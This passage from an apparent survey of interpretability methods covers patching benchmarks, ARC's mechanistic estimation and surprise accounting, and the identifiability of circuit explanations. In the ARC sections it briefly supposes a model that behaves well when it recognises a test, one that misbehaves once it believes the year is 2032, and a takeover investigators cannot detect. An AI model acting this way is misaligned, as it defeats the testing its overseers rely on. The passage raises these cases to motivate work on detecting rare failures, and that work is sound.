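| Random choice | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching, averages | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Attribution patching, altered inputs | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| The same, combining gradients from several inputs | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.22 |

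Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effects of patches, which takes much less computation than making every patch. The version that uses averages as replacements is at a disadvantage because the benchmark uses altered inputs. This fits Miller and colleagues' finding that the choice of replacement matters. In Llama, all three versions do worse on the science questions than on the indirect-object task.

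Entrants improved some of these scores by averaging several methods, or by discarding connections that seemed helpful on some samples of the data and harmful on others. The gains were small and inconsistent. Discarding such connections gave a score of 0.02 on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 but 0.45 on multiple choice in Llama. Arad and colleagues conclude that no method is clearly best.

The other half of the benchmark uses interchange intervention accuracy to test whether a method can locate a variable. In all but one of the 14 comparisons, DAS scored higher, averaged over layers, than a method that selects individual neurons. Features from sparse autoencoders did worse than ordinary neurons in every comparison where both had results, which is disappointing for a technique designed to produce more meaningful units.

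The only team to enter this half added non-linear functions to DAS, which raised the average accuracy for locating a city's country in Llama from 58 to 70 per cent. Arad and colleagues warn that such a flexible method might itself learn to calculate the variable, even if the model never does.

### Testing explanations of larger models

One account of how a model answers multiple-choice questions is that it works out the position of the right option and then converts that position into a letter. Interventions support this account. Arad and colleagues report that, at the best layer in Llama, using DAS to swap the position produced the predicted answer 91 per cent of the time, and swapping the letter did so 100 per cent of the time.

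The idea that models add two-digit numbers by storing a carried 1, as people do on paper, had less support. Its best score was 65 per cent in Llama and 44 per cent in the smaller Gemma-2 2B. Swapping the entire activation vector in Gemma scored 35 per cent.

A model may also handle different examples of the same task in different ways. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested for this in GPT-2 small and two models with 7 and 8 billion weights. They varied each task's wording, difficulty or subject, found a circuit for each version, and tried it on the others. Both circuits worked on both versions in only 43 of 136 pairs. In one task, the model must say which object is in a particular box. Qwen2.5-7B's circuit for questions about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions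 about the eighth.

A single high score can hide such differences. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with the box questions and searched for one circuit in Llama. The resulting circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes, about as high as or higher than the circuits found for each task alone. Yet the addition circuit scored −0.17 on the boxes, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition. Almost all the connections in the mixed circuit came from one or both of the separate circuits, so the search had apparently merged two mechanisms into one circuit. Rai and colleagues now group prompts by which connections matter for them before searching for circuits, and treat each group as a hypothesis to test with further interventions.

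## The case for estimates without guarantees

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) want to deduce a best guess from a network's weights. This estimate would be weaker evidence than a proof but would explain more than a set of test runs.

### Assuming no structure until somebody finds it

ARC objects that a proof must allow for every way the parts of a network could interact, including ways unrelated to the behaviour in question. That is why small errors compounded in the max-of-four bounds. A tighter bound would often require proving that the leftover parts contain no hidden pattern, and the absence of a pattern is very hard to prove. ARC's example is the digits of π. We expect a tenth of them to be zeros because nothing about π seems to favour one digit over another, but that argument is not a proof.

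ARC wants to allow arguments like this one. Its researchers presume that quantities are independent until somebody points out a relationship between them, and then they revise the estimate. They call such an argument a heuristic explanation, or a mechanistic estimate when it produces a number.

Interpretability researchers already reason this way. If a neuron that detects curves connects strongly to a neuron in a later layer, they may conclude that the later neuron detects curves too, without checking that no third neuron cancels the first one's effect, as a proof would require. ARC's estimate for the max-of-four network roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the error terms instead of assuming the worst about them. The estimate was much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds were.

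Sampling can also give an accurate estimate, but it doesn't explain the answer. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* illustrates this with a network that takes n bits as input. A rough analysis of the weights suggests that its average output is 0, but it outputs 1 on each of a hundred random inputs. Someone relying on sampling would conclude that the average is about 1. A mechanistic estimator can count only the hundred inputs it has checked, so its estimate rises to 100/2ⁿ and can't go higher without an explanation of why the network outputs 1.

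ARC never assumes that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour, either for a whole model or for any part of it. This rule looks unreasonable when the sample is a good one, but Winer (2026) explains in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that the reason for it is deception. A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test could behave differently elsewhere.

### Counting surprise in bits

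If an explanation need not be a proof, researchers need another way to tell a good one from a bad one. ARC's method, surprise accounting, measures how surprising a behaviour remains once we have the explanation, and adds the cost of the explanation itself:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so correctly calling a fair coin toss carries one bit.

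ARC's example is a logic circuit made of AND, OR and NOT gates. It feeds eight true-or-false inputs into two halves with seven AND or OR gates each, and a final gate combines their outputs. The wiring looks random, but the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs.

| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
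| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 bits |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 bits |
| Also: the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 bits |
| Also: the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 bits |

With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs is like a coin toss that landed on TRUE. An OR gate with random inputs gives TRUE three-quarters of the time, so knowing that the final gate is an OR reduces the surprise of each output from one bit to log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits. Specifying that the gate is an OR rather than an AND takes one bit.

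The NOT gates follow a pattern across 15 pairs of matching connections in the two halves, and describing it takes one bit per pair. The pattern makes the halves tend to disagree, which raises the estimated chance of TRUE to 0.78125, an improvement that barely justifies the 15 bits. It takes seven more bits to specify that wherever one half has an AND, the other has an OR. Since NOT (a AND b) is the same as (NOT a) OR (NOT b), the two patterns together mean that one half always computes the opposite of the other. One of them must be TRUE, so the final OR gate always gives TRUE.

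Surprise accounting also shows when to stop looking for a better explanation. ARC built the circuit by generating one half at random and then negating it to make the other half. This fixes the same 23 two-way choices that the explanation lists, so there is no reason to expect an explanation with less total surprise. For a trained network, the figure corresponding to these 23 choices is the amount of selection that training applied to the weights. If a network has memorised some facts and no explanation with less total surprise accounts for its answers, a lookup table counts as a full explanation.

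### The matching sampling principle

In practice, ARC now uses a test that it considers easier. An estimate passes if it is at least as accurate as random sampling with the same amount of computation. The matching sampling principle is the conjecture that a mechanistic estimate can always pass this test.

Let M be a network with weights θ that takes a context c and a random input x. According to the principle, every architecture has an estimator G such that, for any weights, there is an explanation π, not much longer than the list of weights, that makes three things true for every tolerance ε:

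- G takes no longer, up to a constant factor, than running the network on 1/ε² inputs.
- E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x M(c, x)].
- G is mechanistic.

The right-hand side of the inequality is the squared error we would expect from sampling 1/ε² inputs. The context prevents π from simply containing the network's average output, because a short π can't list the answers for every possible context.

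The intuition is that a pattern too strong to be chance must have a cause. Suppose a rough analysis of a logic circuit with 100 inputs predicts that it outputs TRUE half the time, but the real figure is 49 per cent. About 10,000 samples would reveal the gap. The cause might be that several gates reuse the same inputs, and then π can record this and G can correct its estimate. Or perhaps only ten inputs matter, and the circuit happens to output TRUE on 49 per cent of their 1,024 combinations. Then π lists the ten inputs and G checks the combinations.

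An explanation is of little use if nobody can find it, so ARC has another version of the conjecture, in which an algorithm tracks the network's training and builds the explanation π alongside it. This would take about as long as the training itself, roughly doubling the total computation. The explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, since only G has to use it.

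The principle still isn't a precise mathematical statement, because "mechanistic" has no formal definition. ARC hoped to avoid this problem by showing that some mechanistic estimator always does strictly better than sampling, so that researchers could search for estimators with that purely mathematical property. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, which they checked in Lean. They say the counterexample does not refute the matching sampling principle itself. They also note that some methods beat random sampling by spreading their test inputs more evenly, which involves no understanding of the network.

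### Trained networks with 10, 32 and 432 weights

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of very small trained networks for testing explanations. ARC has spent the most time on a family of networks that take in a list one number at a time and output the position of the second-largest number.

The smallest member of this family has 10 weights and handles lists of two, so it only picks the smaller number. The difference between its two logits follows a linear formula in each of six regions of inputs. In four regions, the formula always favours the right answer. In the other two, the network compares the numbers using weightings that agree to about one part in 2,000. From this, ARC used a handful of operations to calculate an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. Estimating it by sampling would have taken tens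 of thousands of runs. The total surprise is about 40 bits, which is plausibly as much selection as training applied, and ARC considers the network fully understood.

The next network has 32 weights, handles lists of length three and is right 98.5 per cent of the time. Checking every region would no longer count as a good explanation, so the researchers used approximate symmetries to treat similar regions together. Their estimate is roughly as efficient as sampling, and they think they "more-or-less" understand the network.

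The third network has 432 weights and 16 neurons, and is right on 95.3 per cent of lists of ten numbers. ARC has worked out what parts of it do. One neuron stores the largest number before the current one, and another stores how far the current number exceeds it. On the list 3, 5, 4, the pair holds 0 and 3, then 3 and 2, then 5 and 0, so their sum is always the largest number so far. Three more neurons use this pair to calculate related quantities, such as the largest number when one item is left out. ARC used the same idea to build a network by hand that is right 99 per cent of the time.

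ARC counts this as a failure, though many interpretability papers would present it as a successful account of a circuit. It counts as a failure because most of the other 11 neurons are densely connected, and the researchers can't turn what they know into a good estimate of the network's accuracy. They would consider matching sampling on this network a major breakthrough.

Paul Christiano, who has returned to lead ARC, made the same concession later in 2026. In the comments on his post *Returning to ARC*, he wrote that explaining the AlgZoo models would be "a huge milestone". A commenter replied that they had already calculated the exact accuracy of the 432-weight network, but their code is private. Their figure is also identical to one obtained by sampling, which would be odd if the two were calculated independently, because sampling introduces error.

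### Predicting a random network's average output

ARC has had more success with untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) study multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are layers of neurons without attention. They give each network random weights and estimate its average output when the inputs are independent and follow a standard bell curve.

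In the first layer, we can easily calculate a neuron's average output without running the neuron. If a ReLU neuron has weights of 3 and 4 on two such inputs, the weighted sum also follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so the neuron's average output is 5/√(2π), or about 2.

Later layers are harder because their activations no longer follow a bell curve and are no longer independent. Cumulant propagation handles this by tracking the activations' cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order ones are variances and covariances. Higher orders describe departures from the bell curve, including relationships among three or more neurons. The algorithm calculates each layer's cumulants from the previous layer's, and applies the presumption of independence by ignoring those above a chosen order K. This works in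 a wide random network because each neuron adds up many weakly related signals, so the ignored relationships have little effect. The squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ, where n is the number of neurons per layer.

Wu and colleagues prove that, for networks of fixed depth and a small enough target error, the fastest version of their algorithm reaches a squared error of about ε² in time proportional to n/ε². Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². The theorem covers polynomial activation functions, not ReLU, and it bounds the average error over random networks, so it doesn't guarantee the estimate for any one network.

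The experiments used ReLU networks with 256 neurons per layer. With two hidden layers, the best versions outperformed sampling by a factor of around 1,000. With four, the factor was usually between 10 and 100 and sometimes more than 100. With eight, the algorithm did worse than sampling when it tracked fourth-order cumulants.

The natural next step was to test deeper networks. ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd launched a public contest in which entrants receive the weights of random networks and must estimate each neuron's average activation within a fixed limit on computation. They may use any method, including sampling. In the first phase, the networks had 32 layers of 256 neurons, and AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods tended to be variations of sampling.

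*Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) describes one such entry, which replaced random inputs with a fixed set spread evenly in all directions. The entry scored 4.2 times better than ordinary sampling. The same inputs work for every network, so the improvement comes from how the inputs are arranged rather than from any insight into the weights.

Entrants also improved on cumulant propagation. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a participant's digest written with the help of a language model, reports that Team Puffi cut the error of the third-order version by 77 per cent by summarising the fourth-order relationships instead of dropping them. Their error was still about eight times the error from using evenly spread inputs. The organisers then switched to networks with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons, partly to give cumulant methods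 a better chance. The second phase closed to entries on 17 October 2026.

### Estimating failures too rare to sample

ARC wants to beat sampling mainly because some disasters could be too rare to turn up in a sample. Low-probability estimation is the problem of calculating how often such an event would happen. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves well until it believes the year is 2032. Testers could show it fake newspapers from 2032, but a capable model might notice an error, such as the wrong name for the president.

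With a good estimator, the testers wouldn't have to get every detail right. They could fill in the names at random, and a few combinations might pass the model's checks even if the testers never learned which. The estimator might then show, from the model's internals, that three neurons each check one detail and that the model misbehaves when all three are active. If each is active on one input in a million, independently of the others, the chance of misbehaviour is 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring the three rates separately would take about three million samples, compared with about 10¹⁸ to observe the failure itself.

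Hilton's team tested estimators on small language models with one to four layers. As a harmless stand-in for a disaster, they estimated the probability that a model would rank a particular token, such as "tree", as the most likely next one. The true probabilities ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. Each method could use about as much computation as running the model 100,000 times.

The best method based on the model's internals split the final activations from each run into two parts and assumed that the parts were independent. Every first part could then be combined with every second part, so 100,000 runs would supply 10 billion combinations. This method did better than ordinary sampling, but importance sampling did better still. Importance sampling chooses inputs that make the event more likely, then corrects for having done so. If an input is a thousand times as common in the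 test as in ordinary use, each event it produces counts for a thousandth. Hilton acknowledges that the method based on internals used only the last layer, so the comparison was a weak test of deeper analysis.

Cumulant propagation did better on this problem in random networks. Wu and colleagues used it to estimate how often an output would exceed a high threshold, with about as much computation as running the network 5,695 times. Its typical error was below 30 per cent even for events with a probability of about one in 570,000, which a sample of 5,695 runs would almost always miss.

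### Christiano's odds, and what could go wrong

Winer describes how ARC would use these tools on a powerful model. Researchers would record structure as training adds it to the weights and use it to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. They would train the model to reduce that estimate, without needing to observe a failure in testing.

Christiano presents the plan as a backup in case existing methods of alignment and control break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, which he gives a 20 to 30 per cent chance. ARC's approach depends on two conjectures. The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations. He thinks this is very likely, since mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained almost every surprising pattern they have found. The second is that finding an explanation for a network is not much harder than training the network, and he gives this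 less than even odds. Overall, he estimates a 10 per cent chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals include automatically finding explanations for models trained on real-world data. If ARC is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant probability that it will find out within 6 to 12 months.

The biggest gap is between random networks and trained ones. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) describes the random case as part of the "base case" of an induction, and the step to trained networks as much harder. Training selects weights that work together, so a relationship that is negligible in a random network may be the whole mechanism in a trained one. Wu and colleagues suggest separating the weights into a structured part and a random part, which would probably require a record of training. They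 also need a way to handle real inputs, because the prompts people send to a chatbot, unlike a bell curve, have no formula.

An estimator also needs a definition of the event whose probability it estimates. Christiano told a commenter that an estimator would never output that a model isn't trying to win at chess, but its estimate of the model's chance of winning would fall. Similarly, it could estimate the probability that an investigation would find something badly wrong. He conceded that this would miss a takeover that investigators couldn't detect.

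Hidden structure is a more basic problem for the presumption of independence. Before ARC pointed out the pattern of AND and OR gates, the best estimate was that the logic circuit would output TRUE 78 per cent of the time, but it always does. The same mistake could be much worse in a safety test. If the three neurons in the 2032 example all respond to a single internal signal, the chance of failure is one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

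ARC's answer is to build the explanation during training, when the signal first appears, and to divide the model into simple pieces that can't coordinate. But no one has yet shown how to do this for a large model. ARC also doesn't require the estimator to check that its explanation is true, and the accuracy it hopes to guarantee is an average over training runs, so the estimate could still be inaccurate for a particular run. A mistaken interpretation weakens the bound in a compact proof, but a mechanistic estimate that misses a crucial connection can look just as precise as a correct one.

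## Does the evidence single out one mechanism?

Two conflicting explanations of a network can pass all the same tests. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data are compatible with only one value. Méloux and colleagues apply this idea to explanations of neural networks and ask whether the field's usual tests ever rule out all but one.

### 45,000 interpretations of one small network

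Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR (whether two binary inputs differ). The network is small enough that they could test every possible circuit, and 85 circuits gave the right answer every time with the rest of the network removed. When they interpreted the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, they found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

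A single neuron can easily have more than one interpretation. Suppose a neuron's activation is A + B, which can be 0, 1 or 2. The neuron computes A OR B if we count anything above 0.5 as "true", and A AND B if we count only values above 1.5. Each choice of threshold limits how we can interpret later neurons, but often still leaves several possibilities.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the activations. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", and the two versions have different intermediate steps. They found 159 mappings between these algorithms and the activations for which every interchange intervention gave the predicted answer, and both versions were among them. A perfect interchange score therefore didn't show which algorithm the network used, or where.

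These counts exaggerate the problem in some ways. Some of the 85 circuits may differ only by a connection that does nothing. XOR also has only four inputs (plus the small amount of noise the researchers added), so there are few ways to tell explanations apart. When they trained a network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates.

But larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. A language model has to compute far more than these networks do, which might rule out many rival explanations, but it also has far more neurons. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models has to show why. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 working circuits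 in the last few layers alone.

### A mapping that does the algorithm's work

Interchange interventions depend on a mapping between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables. Distributed alignment search (DAS) normally restricts this mapping to a rotation, but the general definition of causal abstraction has no such restriction. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, if the mapping can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that does the task, so the test can't distinguish between those algorithms.

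Two of the assumptions show why. The first is that every input produces a different activation at each layer, so no information about the input is lost. The second is that each layer has some activation that leads to each possible answer. Take a network that adds the digits a, b and c, and suppose we claim that it first calculates a + b. A complex enough mapping can recover all three digits from the activation and calculate a + b itself. After a swap, it can work out what the algorithm would answer and choose an activation that makes the network give that answer. The claim passes even if the network never calculates a + b. (The other assumptions are that the inputs can be listed, that the algorithm's steps fit the order of the network's layers, and that the network does the task.)

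The theorem proves only that such a mapping exists. Sutter and colleagues tested whether training can produce one, using a small network that takes two pairs of items and reports true when the items match in both pairs or in neither. With rotations, the interchange score fell sharply in the third layer, which suggested that the variables were easier to find in earlier layers. With a flexible non-linear mapping, the score was nearly perfect in every layer, so this apparent difference between layers disappeared. The flexible mapping also scored over 80 per cent on an untrained network with random weights.

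The results for language models were more extreme. Sutter and colleagues used the task in which GPT-2 predicts who receives the drink. They aligned a simple algorithm almost perfectly with randomly initialised Pythia models, and also aligned it with trained models too small to have learned the task.

One reply is to allow only linear mappings. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, the linear mapping's score rose roughly as the model learned the task, which is what we would expect from a method that measures something real. But some researchers have found concepts that networks seem to store non-linearly. A linear mapping could miss these, while an unrestricted mapping can find a mechanism that isn't there, which is the dilemma in the paper's title. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear mappings but admit that they can't justify the preference formally. Even the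 linear mapping sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so it may have learned part of the task itself.

Testing the mapping on new material is a more promising check. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the flexible mapping scored low, apparently because it had memorised facts about particular names. The theorem's mapping is in effect a huge lookup table, so this check guards against such mappings in practice. However, a mapping could still pass by learning a general rule that the network doesn't use.

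### Swaps that activate an unused pathway

Rotations can also mislead. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) describe how a swap can change the answer in the predicted way through a pathway the network doesn't normally use.

Suppose a component has two activations, d and e. The first, d, is 2 on the source prompt and 0 on the base prompt, but no later part of the network uses it. The second, e, is 0 on both prompts, and raising it would change the answer. If we swap the whole component, (2, 0) replaces (0, 0) and the answer stays the same. But DAS can choose a diagonal axis that mixes d and e equally. Swapping only the position along that axis moves the base activation from (0, 0) to (1, 1), which raises e and changes the answer.

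The two prompts differ along the diagonal axis only because d differs between them, and changes along that axis affect the output only through e. Neither activation carries the information from the prompt to the answer. Makelov and colleagues expect this to be common in blocks of neurons, because many combinations of activations in such a block have no effect on the output of the matrix that follows it.

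In GPT-2, Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction in one block of neurons that seemed to encode the position of a name, although the block plays almost no part in the name circuit. They also used DAS to find a direction in the residual stream that encodes the same information, and confirmed its role with further experiments. DAS can therefore find real mechanisms, but a high score alone doesn't distinguish them from false ones. The same effect may explain why researchers could change a model's answer about a fact, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, by editing layers that didn't appear to store it. Makelov and colleagues show that such an edit can work by activating a dormant pathway.

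*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) argues that the definition of an illusion is too broad because it also covers explanations that seem intuitive and desirable. It attributes the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their mappings.

The adding network shows how an explanation can be hard to classify. Let S be a + b, and suppose one neuron holds S + c, another holds S − c, and the network outputs the first. The neurons hold 6 and 0 on the input (1, 2, 3), and 6 and 4 on (2, 3, 1). The first neuron is the same on both inputs and nothing uses the second, just like e and d above. Yet if we replace S on the first input with its value from the second and keep c the same, the network answers 8, as the algorithm predicts, since 5 + 3 = 8. So it is true that a researcher can change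 S without changing c, but false that later parts of the network use S separately from c, because they use only the total. Much of the dispute arises because people don't say which of these claims they mean.

Interventions often produce activations that never occur naturally, and activating a dormant pathway is one example. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) explain this geometrically in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. If a network's natural activations all lie within a circle of radius 1, both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are possible, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. They tested three common methods, including a version of DAS, and each produced activations that differed from the natural ones.

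This isn't always harmful, because later layers may ignore the difference, but Grant and colleagues construct a small network in which it matters. The network outputs "A" when any of three neurons is active, and natural A inputs activate only the first or the second. To turn a B input into an A, the researchers added the average difference between the two classes to its activations. The output changed to A as intended, but for one of the two B inputs the change came entirely from the third neuron. Anyone who checked only the outputs would have thought the intervention had reproduced the normal mechanism.

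As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues penalise DAS during training for moving activations away from natural ones. In a language model with 7 billion weights, a small penalty brought the activations closer to natural ones without lowering the interchange score. In a synthetic task, mappings that stayed closer to natural activations also tended to work better on new classes. Grant and colleagues warn that staying closer to natural activations makes hidden pathways less likely to affect the result but doesn't rule them out.

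### What patching one component at a time can't detect

Even if all the activations are natural, an experimenter might never test the combination that would distinguish two explanations. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) analyse this problem mathematically in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*

Suppose component A feeds component B, and their activations are a and b. Normally b equals a, and both are 0 on the clean input. The output is a + b under one hypothesis and a + b + a(b − a) under a rival hypothesis.

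| Experiment | a | b | First hypothesis | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patch A to 2 and let B respond | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Patch B to 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Patch A to 2 and hold B at 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Patch A to 2 and B to 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |

If we patch only A, b changes to match a, so b − a is zero. If we patch only B, a stays at zero. The extra term a(b − a) is therefore zero in every experiment that patches a single component. It can be nonzero only when we patch both. For example, it equals 2 when a = 2 and b = 3.

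The difference matters when someone measures B's effect once and uses that measurement to describe the whole circuit. When A is at its clean value, setting B to 3 adds 3 to the output under both hypotheses. When A is 2, the same change to B adds 3 under the first hypothesis but 9 under the second.

Patching one component at a time leaves a larger share of the formula undetermined as the number of components grows. Kadu and colleagues consider formulas in which each term multiplies at most three activations, counting repeats. With two components, such a formula has ten coefficients, and patching can determine only seven independent combinations of them. With five components, it has 56 coefficients and patching can determine only 16 independent combinations, so 71 per cent of the combinations remain undetermined.

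These figures apply when the connections between components are linear. If the connection includes the normalisation step found in most transformers, only more complicated terms can go completely undetected. If it is a simple softmax, no terms can. Kadu and colleagues examined 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two Qwen models with 8 and 9 billion weights. Patching one component at a time was always at least slightly sensitive to the formulas they tested. But in 171 of the runs, the predicted interaction was over ten times more visible, by mean square, when they patched both components.

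The obvious reply is to patch components jointly, and the first such result on a well-known circuit is reassuring. In GPT-2's name circuit, "name mover" heads copy a name to the output, and other heads steer them away from the repeated name. Kadu and colleagues set a name mover's output to various values, with a steering head's output either left unchanged or replaced. In the median run, replacing the steering head's output changed the name mover's effect by only 2.62 per cent of the effect's typical size. The largest change within a run was typically 17.4 per cent. A replication on 24 new prompts met both of the team's preregistered criteria for a small change.

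The team still calls the result exploratory. They had planned to compare these heads with others that play no known part in the circuit, but most of the effects in the comparison heads were too close to rounding error. Forcing a name mover's output also bypasses an important part of the mechanism, because the steering heads work mainly by changing which name the name movers attend to. The result therefore supports adding together only the two heads' direct effects.

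### Assumptions that papers leave unstated

Each of these problems violates an assumption. For instance, a patching experiment identifies a mechanism only if the patch didn't activate a dormant pathway. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) argue that interpretability papers should list such assumptions, as economists do when they make causal claims. Lin and Liu want authors to say whether a claim is causal, explain what identifies the cause, test the main assumptions and describe what would change if they failed.

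Their audit of 30 papers found none with a dedicated section on identification assumptions, but the coders read only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could not have seen such a section. A smaller audit covered the main text of ten papers. It also found no dedicated sections, although six of the papers discussed some assumptions. More tellingly, between 19 and 26 of the 30 papers offered a good score, such as high faithfulness, as support for a causal claim without saying why the score would identify the cause. The range is wide because the coders often disagreed.

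A paper can address a problem without giving it a separate section. Lin and Liu criticise the original study of GPT-2's name circuit for not stating that the circuit has to be complete, but that study tested for completeness and reported that the circuit failed the hardest version of the test.

Joshi and colleagues make a similar criticism using Pearl's causal ladder. They argue that patching is evidence about interventions, but the claims built on it often go further. Patching shows that changing a component is one way to change the output, not that the component is necessary or is the only mechanism. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, they found that readers could take roughly half to be stronger than the evidence. They based this partly on verbs such as "encodes", which researchers use loosely, and they see the result as a sign of unsettled terminology rather than unreliable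 findings.

Counterfactuals about a single case, the top rung of the ladder, are easier to test in a neural network than in medicine. A doctor can't find out what would have happened to the same patient without the treatment, but a researcher can run the same prompt again with one activation changed. The difficulty is deciding what else to hold fixed. Removing GPT-2's three name movers had little effect because backup heads took over. The name movers are therefore barely necessary if the backups can respond, but they may matter a great deal if a researcher holds the backups at their original values. Both answers are correct, because whether a head is necessary depends on what else is held fixed.

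### Can several explanations be good enough?

Some researchers doubt that a unique explanation is needed. Méloux and colleagues discuss the view that an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict and control a network, and they note that Wu, Geiger and colleagues defend DAS partly on these grounds. There is a precedent in physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world differently but make the same predictions.

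The comparison with physics works only for explanations that predict the same result for every possible experiment. Many rival explanations of a network do so only for the experiments already tried. The two formulas for A and B predict the same result whenever a researcher patches one component, but different results when both components change. Explanations that place the same algorithm in different neurons can also predict different results when one of those neurons fails.

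Joshi and colleagues raise the same objection to "pragmatic" interpretability, which judges methods by their results on practical test tasks. Success on a test task is evidence about a wider goal only if it rules out explanations that would also succeed on the task but fail at the goal. They give the example of classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features, which can work well on familiar data but fail on new kinds of data. The pragmatic standard is reasonable for someone who can list the inputs and interventions that matter, but hard to apply to a model that will be used in situations nobody has listed.

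### Do short, tight proofs favour true explanations?

A proof can establish a network's accuracy without showing what mechanism produces it. Brute force, which checks every input, gives the tightest possible bound on accuracy but explains nothing. The claim that proofs test explanations therefore applies only to proofs that are both short and tight. Gross and colleagues argue that such proofs are hard to find without understanding the mechanism.

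A compact proof can't rely on a false statement about the weights, because its program has to calculate or bound everything it uses. For example, the program can treat the effect of position as small only after calculating or bounding that effect. An interchange score doesn't protect against a mapping that itself creates the variable it is supposed to find.

A proof can succeed while leaving out half of the mechanism. Suppose a network has two separate routes that each give the right answer a lead of 10 on every input, for a total lead of 20. One explanation describes only the first route. If a quick calculation shows that the second route can never reduce the lead by more than 5, the proof guarantees a lead of at least 5, and therefore perfect accuracy. An explanation that describes only the second route could give the same guarantee. Both proofs are short, and neither accuracy bound could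 be tighter. Yet the explanations describe different mechanisms, and neither predicts that the network would keep working if the route it describes failed.

Trying to prove a bound on the lead itself would expose the gap, because each explanation would guarantee a lead of only 5 when the true lead is 20. How well a proof tests an explanation therefore depends on what it proves, and proving accuracy is a less demanding test than proving the size of the lead.

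The bound also depends on how the proof bounds the parts the explanation leaves out. In one family of max-of-four proofs, Gross and colleagues simplified the direct path from the last token to the output, and the proof guaranteed an accuracy of 0.633 on average. When they bounded the leftover part using only singular values, a general measure of a matrix's size, the guarantee fell to about 0.000003. The two proofs needed roughly the same computation and left about as many numbers unexplained. A poor bound can therefore reflect a crude inequality rather than a poor explanation, so comparing two explanations by their bounds is fair only if the mathematicians have worked equally hard on both.

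The length of a proof is an imperfect measure of simplicity too. "Run the network on every input" is a very simple instruction, but it gives the longest proof. *Evaluating Explanations* notes that different measures of simplicity can rank explanations differently, and leaves the choice between them as an open problem. In experiments on XOR, Méloux and colleagues found that preferring smaller circuits still left more than one explanation.

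Gross and colleagues have what they call suggestive evidence that faithful explanations give tighter bounds. But that evidence mostly bears on a different question, which is how well one simplification fits different networks. To show that true explanations give tighter bounds than false ones, researchers would have to compare a true and a false explanation of the same network.

The study of networks that combine rearrangements came closer to singling out one mechanism, because a failed proof exposed differences that two rival accounts had left out. But an account that the researchers thought was partly right also got a bound of zero. A short, tight proof is good evidence that an explanation captures enough of the mechanism to produce the behaviour in the theorem, but much weaker evidence against a rival explanation that nobody has tried to turn into a proof.

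### A test with known answers

Researchers could test how well a method identifies mechanisms by trying it on networks whose mechanisms they already know. They would build two networks that give the same output on every input but use different algorithms. To find the largest of four numbers, for example, one network could attend to the largest number and copy it, while the other compared the numbers in pairs. A second team, not told which network used which algorithm, would then use the method to test both explanations on each network.

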